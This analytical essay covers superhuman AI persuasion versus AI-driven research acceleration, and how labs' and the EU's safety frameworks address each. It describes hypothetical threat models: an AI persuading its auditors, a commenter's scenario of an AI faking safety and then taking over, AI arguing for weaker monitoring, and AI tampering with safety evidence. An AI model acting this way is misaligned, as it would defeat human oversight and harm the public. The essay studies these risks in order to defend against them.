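The people who deploy persuasive AI are the most obvious beneficiaries. Hackenburg and colleagues think it could strengthen large companies, political campaigns and states, which already spend heavily on influence and could use AI to replace the professionals who run their text campaigns. But cheap and widely available AI could also help small charities and activists compete with richer rivals. If everyone had equally persuasive AI, the rich would probably still have an advantage because they could afford to reach more people.

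Companies that build AI could gain influence even if all their customers had equal access to it. As Hackenburg and colleagues point out, a developer can decide which positions its models will argue for. If both sides in a referendum used the same model and it produced weaker arguments for one of them, the developer would have given the other side an advantage without making a public argument.

Amodei, who runs an AI company, includes such companies among the groups he fears could misuse AI to seize power. He ranks them below the Chinese Communist Party, democracies with advanced AI, and undemocratic countries with large data centres. AI companies have the models, the expertise and contact with millions of users, but they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure.

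*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes how a company's leaders might get around that. In its hypothetical scenario, an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to their company's next AI system and gradually use it to gain power for themselves. A traditional coup needs many human conspirators, but AI could do much of their work. The plotters would then have fewer people to persuade, so their AI's persuasiveness might matter less than its other skills.

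An AI could gain power for itself only if it pursued its own aims across many separate conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that such an AI might influence the people who audit it. Persuading them would be efficient because there are few auditors and their decisions affect how much freedom the AI gets.

One commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* asks what an AI would do with its new power if it still needed people to run the economy, and how the result would differ from a chief executive imposing a set of values. Another answers that the AI would convince everyone it was safe, speed up the building of robots that could replace people, and then take over. Until those robots existed, people could still stop working for the AI if they realised what was happening. They might find it difficult to tell, though, because an executive can look much the same whether the plan is their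 own or an AI's.

### Rival persuaders and other defences

People resist grabs for power in a way that computers don't resist being hacked. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* responds to a sceptical friend of the author, who thinks the market for power is roughly efficient, in that people notice new ways of gaining power and adapt. The author replies that revolutions are common and that some dictators have kept power for life. Both could be right, since societies may block most attempts to seize power but fail to block one during a crisis.

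If rivals also have persuasive AI, much of its effect should cancel out. Participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments talked to one persuader about each issue, while voters in a contested election hear from both sides. Less of the effect cancels out when one side controls the platform, or when the target is an official whom no rival knows to contact. Competition also doesn't guarantee that the better argument wins. Kokotajlo thought that outcome was possible but unlikely, judging by the previous two decades of the internet.

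A defensive AI could check claims while a person reads them. People seem to need this help, because Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and its audience's sense that it had lied or made things up. Labelling messages as AI-generated is a weaker defence, because earlier research did not find that it made them less persuasive.

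A fact-checker would not catch an argument that uses only true claims and leaves out the inconvenient ones. An AI defending its users against such arguments would have to judge whether the whole argument was fair, and its users would have to trust that judgement. Whoever controlled the defensive AI would then have a great deal of influence too.

Verification protects best against requests for access or money. A bank can call a customer back on a known number, and a company can require two people to approve a dangerous change. If an AI independently had a 5% chance of persuading each person, it would have a 0.25% chance of persuading both. The protection is weaker if both people rely on the same AI for advice, because their mistakes are no longer independent. Identity checks can keep fake accounts off a platform, but verification can't stop an AI from persuading real people to join a movement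 or change their vote.

Persuasion fades, which limits some routes to power much more than others. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people again months later, most of the AI's effect had gone, and the effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4 percentage points. The AI was still 1.5 points ahead of the humans (confidence interval 0.5 to 2.4), but a movement would struggle to survive on effects that small. Fading matters less when persuasion only has to work once, as when an official is talked into handing over a password, because regretting it the next day doesn't undo the damage.

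An AI that talks to the same people every week might also be able to renew its influence before that influence fades. Hackenburg and colleagues list this as a question for future research, since their experiments do not show whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or add to it.

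## What would change if persuasion came first

A company or government could use superhumanly persuasive AI to gain money, followers and permission, or use AI that is superhuman at AI research to build better AI. The order in which these two skills arrive matters mainly because they grow so differently.

### How the two skills grow

Money gained through persuasion improves the AI only if somebody spends it on research, for example on computing power or staff. Developers could also train the AI on records of its successful conversations, but each further gain would be harder to confirm.

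How much the research feedback loop speeds up progress depends on what else the research needs. In Cotra's simple model, researchers' work and experiments matter equally:

software progress = √(speed of researchers' work × computing power for experiments)

Each quantity is a multiple of its normal level. Doubling either input makes software progress about 1.41 times as fast, and doubling both makes it twice as fast.

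Suppose each round of research produces an AI that doubles the speed of researchers' work in the next round, while computing power stays the same. Researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each improvement may need more progress than the last. If it needs d times as much:

length of next round = length of this round × d ÷ 1.41

| Progress needed, relative to the previous round (d) | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
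|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | 8.5 | 6.0 | 4.2 |
| 1.2 | 12 months | 10.2 | 8.6 | 7.3 |
| 1.41 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 1.6 | 12 months | 13.6 | 15.4 | 17.4 |

These numbers are illustrative, and the true value of d is very uncertain. Without extra computing power, the loop speeds up only if d is below 1.41. With d at 1.6, rounds would still get shorter if computing power for experiments grew by more than 28% per round. A single large purchase of computing power would shorten only one round, after which rounds would start getting longer again.

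### Bostrom on intelligence amplification

Bostrom calls an AI's skill at improving its own intelligence "intelligence amplification." He singles it out among his six superpowers because an AI could use it to acquire the other five. For example, *Superintelligence 8* points out that an AI that is brilliant at AI research but clumsy with people could give itself better social skills.

An AI that was superb at persuasion but knew nothing about AI research could still advance the research by recruiting human researchers or raising the money to hire them. This would be slower than using research ability to improve persuasion, because those people would work at their usual speed.

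Limited computing power weakens Bostrom's argument less than one might expect, because he needs the AI to keep improving but not to improve faster and faster. Even in the bottom row of the table, researchers work eight times as fast after three rounds, or about three and a half years. But a slow loop gives rivals time to catch up and governments time to respond, so the AI might acquire the other skills without gaining a decisive lead.

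The time experiments take is a bigger obstacle when an AI is learning to persuade. An AI company with millions of users could test thousands of short conversations in a day. But to find out whether an AI can change someone's ideology over six months, researchers have to wait six months, even if a very clever AI designed the experiment. If there is also a low limit on how persuasive an AI can be, better research would get an AI to that limit sooner without raising it.

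### How each skill could help the other

The simplest way for persuasion to speed up research is to win money for computing power. The leading companies already have so much computing power that the effect would be hard to notice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. If a persuasive AI secured another $80 billion and the share spent on experiments stayed the same, software progress would be only about 5% faster. A small company could gain much more, because the same sum might multiply its computing power many times.

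Persuasion could also weaken support for restraints such as monitoring, which can slow AI development. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring of its models has a computing overhead of about 20%. If that applied to all of a company's experiments and its budget stayed fixed, software progress would be about 9% slower. An AI, an investor or an impatient colleague could then argue for less monitoring by pointing to a real benefit, faster progress.

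A persuasive AI may need to convince only a few people. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, the chief executive and one other official make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and a separate trust must also approve if the argument relies heavily on the risks that competitors pose anyway. At least 200 employees see the full risk report, and outside reviewers see some reports, so persuading the two decision-makers might not prevent an objection.

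Anthropic promises to delay development as needed to contain catastrophic risk if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model of its own. The promise lasts only as long as the company believes it has a significant lead. Someone who convinced its leaders that a rival was close behind could therefore end the delay without making any argument about safety.

Persuasion can make little difference to people who already agree, though. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves itself, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't succeed at this. Such a company doesn't need to be persuaded to start the research loop. Regulators, voters, and employees with doubts might still slow it down, and campaigners for restraint could use persuasive AI on them too.

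Progress in AI research would help persuasion more directly than the reverse, since better models and training methods improve both abilities. A company with an AI that is superhuman at research could also have it work on cheap, accurate ways to score whether someone has changed their mind. The shortage of such scores currently holds AI persuasion back.

### Persuasion first

If broadly superhuman persuasion came first, the early winners would be those who already have an audience, such as companies with popular chatbots, governments and well-funded political movements. A company that was behind in AI research could try to catch up by turning its audience into money and political support.

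People would probably get a long warning. Researchers can measure persuasion in an afternoon and publish the result, as they did in 2026, and large campaigns and scams leave witnesses. Banks, schools and election officials would have time to learn which defences work before the research loop sped up. The warning would be weaker for influence that builds slowly in private conversations or relies on honest arguments.

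If persuasion came first, people might no longer be able to judge AI independently by the time they needed to. Politicians deciding whether to restrict AI research might have spent years asking AI for advice, including about AI itself. Competition between chatbots would offer less protection on this question than on most, because the companies that run them share a commercial interest in the answer.

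A period of persuasive AI could leave people better or worse prepared, depending on how quickly they learn to resist it. Quiz takers learned to discount a dishonest AI within ten questions because it argued against answers they were sure of. Nobody is sure how fast AI research should go, so people would learn to discount a dishonest AI on that question much more slowly.

### Research first

If AI became superhuman at whole programmes of AI research first, power would go to whichever company or country was ahead in using AI to improve AI and had the computing power to do it. Its audience would hardly matter at first. AI would probably then become very persuasive by Bostrom's route, so people might have only a few rounds of research in which to respond before that happened.

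Outsiders could easily miss the start of an acceleration in AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the document Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its own development until afterwards. A week later it added that this had already happened. If a company can miss an acceleration in its own research, a regulator who sees only the released models has little chance of spotting it in time.

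People's judgement would at least be free from years of AI persuasion, but that would help less because they would have to make decisions quickly and with little information. The people who knew most would work for the company that stood to gain. Anthropic also tells investors that it "may lose visibility across certain processes" as it relies more on Claude, which could make those processes hard for any group of people to understand and control.

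### Both together

The two skills could also arrive at about the same time, for instance because general improvements in AI raise both. The company ahead in research would then gain both kinds of power at once. Its staff, whom everyone else would rely on for warnings, would also be the first people exposed to the AI's persuasion.

Suppose five reviewers check whether a new model is safe, and each has a 30% chance of missing a serious problem. If they work independently, the chance that all five miss it is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. If they all rely on the same AI summary of the evidence, and there is a 10% chance that the summary hides the problem completely, that figure rises to about 10.2%, roughly 42 times as high. Adding reviewers would barely help, because the summary would still hide the problem 10% of the time.

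An honest mistake in the summary would have the same effect, so the AI in this example does not need to be hostile or especially eloquent. A more persuasive AI makes the problem worse because reviewers are less likely to check the original evidence. A company could limit the damage by having some reviewers work without AI, or with a model from a different developer, but those reviewers would be slower just when the research was speeding up.

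This order seems the most dangerous of the three for independent judgement. The warning would be as short as if AI out-researched humans first, and AI would also have influence over the people who would have to give it.

### Which order the rules prepare for

The main published rules are OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Anthropic's policy of July 2026 and the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which AI companies can voluntarily follow to comply with EU law.

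| Rules | Persuasion | AI research |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Not tracked since April 2025 | AI self-improvement is one of three tracked categories |
| Google | One exploratory threshold for harmful manipulation | Two thresholds with stricter security |
| Anthropic | No threshold | One threshold, which Anthropic says it has met |
| EU code | Companies must always assess harmful manipulation | Not one of the four risks they must always assess |

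The companies' rules are mostly written for the case where research comes first. But in 2023, OpenAI published a test version of its framework that tracked persuasion as one of four risks and graded each from low to critical. It later dropped persuasion in an update that *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented as "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most".

OpenAI's stated reasons were that persuasion did not meet its definition of a severe harm and that many of the problems needed solutions from society as a whole. As an example, it cited its support for state laws on tracing the origin of AI content. Such laws would help little against persuasive conversations, since labelling AI messages does not seem to make them less persuasive.

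In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz found OpenAI's argument "entirely unpersuasive". OpenAI's own model o3 called it "logically coherent but strategically unconvincing" and recommended putting persuasion back, although a chatbot's opinion of its maker's policy is weak evidence. Shyam Krishna of the research organisation RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a question for society and regulators rather than as a core risk.

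In August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting its framework because of hacking rather than persuasion. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes early signs that its upcoming Astra model might reach the critical level for cyberattacks, and a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. On 1 September, while still using the existing framework, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model was its first to reach that level.

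Google moved in the opposite direction in September 2025, when Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for AI that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially" change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. A representative said the company had built new tests for this, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025).

Google DeepMind (2026) describes one such study, which measured how often an AI tried to manipulate people and how well those attempts worked. Researchers randomly assigned participants to a comparison group without AI or to one of two AI conditions, which differed in how explicitly the researchers steered the AI. They measured both participants' attitudes and their behaviour.

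In the April 2026 version of its framework, Google still calls the manipulation threshold exploratory and recommends lighter security for it than for AI research. Higher security levels protect a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, from theft by stronger attackers. Google recommends level 2+ for manipulation, level 3 for AI that has substantially accelerated AI progress, and level 4 for AI that can replace any of its AI research teams at comparable cost. Google reasons that manipulation does harm more slowly and that society can defend itself, whereas stolen research AI could quickly give the thief far more powerful systems.

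Persuasion fades, which supports this reasoning for campaigns aimed at the public, but much less for attempts to persuade a single official. Preventing theft also does not stop a company from using its own persuasive model to gain power.

Google's rules for manipulation have another gap, because they require the company to judge its safeguards adequate before it releases a model to outsiders but not before its own staff use it. For misuse by insiders, Google relies on background checks and limits on access. An AI that swayed Google's own researchers might fall under a separate threshold for models that can get around basic oversight, where Google does review risky internal use. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside assessment, criticises the framework for relying on the company's own judgement with little external accountability.

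The EU code gives persuasion the most weight. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, it requires companies to assess four risks every time: harmful manipulation, loss of control, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Companies must repeat the process until every risk is acceptable. Automated AI research isn't named, although it could contribute to a loss of control. Like Google's threshold, the code covers persuasion only when it is harmful manipulation, so an AI that gained influence through honest persuasion might not cross any threshold.

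### Anthropic's threshold for AI research

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) acknowledged the risks of highly persuasive AI in a footnote but left them out because they were "not yet sufficiently understood". The 2026 policy has no persuasion threshold either, even though the experiments against debaters and canvassers had since provided much better evidence. It does call for developers to provide evidence that their models aren't inclined to manipulate people. This evidence concerns what a model tends to do, so a highly persuasive model could pass if it used its skill honestly.

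Anthropic's policy gives AI research its own threshold for much the same reason Bostrom gives, which is that faster AI research could make every other threat in the policy develop very quickly. A model meets the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The threshold also applies if Anthropic sees or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate, as long as automation plausibly accounts for much of the increase and the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

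In Anthropic's example, a normal year of progress makes training nine times as effective, so a year at double the pace would make it 81 times as effective. The company notes that doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the pace, which fits Cotra's model.

Two kinds of dangerous progress would not cross the threshold. Since July 2026, Anthropic has not treated it as crossed if AI makes research much faster but improvements become harder at the same rate, leaving overall progress unchanged (the 1.41 row of the table). The threshold also excludes a doubling that comes from more staff or computing power. If a persuasive AI won a company enough money to double its progress this way, the company would be just as far ahead but would not have met the threshold.

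By February 2026, Anthropic (2026) was finding it increasingly difficult to rule out an earlier, lower threshold for AI research, and said that doing so took more subjective judgement than it would like. On 9 November, it wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the current threshold. The next day, it told investors that it had met that threshold because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The two November statements are compatible because the first is about a single model and the second is about where the research is heading.

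Acting on expectations makes sense if a company cannot recognise an acceleration until it is over. But as Zinner points out, Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. Outsiders also can't check the forecasts, some of which it has withheld. METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures that progress had reached 1.97 times the normal rate by the summer, just short of double. But most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed.

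Anthropic's policy is also the only one of the four that describes the danger of AI gaining both skills together. Anthropic warns that once the threshold is met, AI may be doing much of the research behind safety assessments while also being very good at deception and manipulation. It recommends that developers then consider whether AI has tampered with much of the key evidence. But the recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following such recommendations alone.

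Anthropic does plan to keep records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems. People could hardly read that many records. But if the searching AI had the same flaws as the AI it was checking, the company would be in the same position as the five reviewers with one summary.
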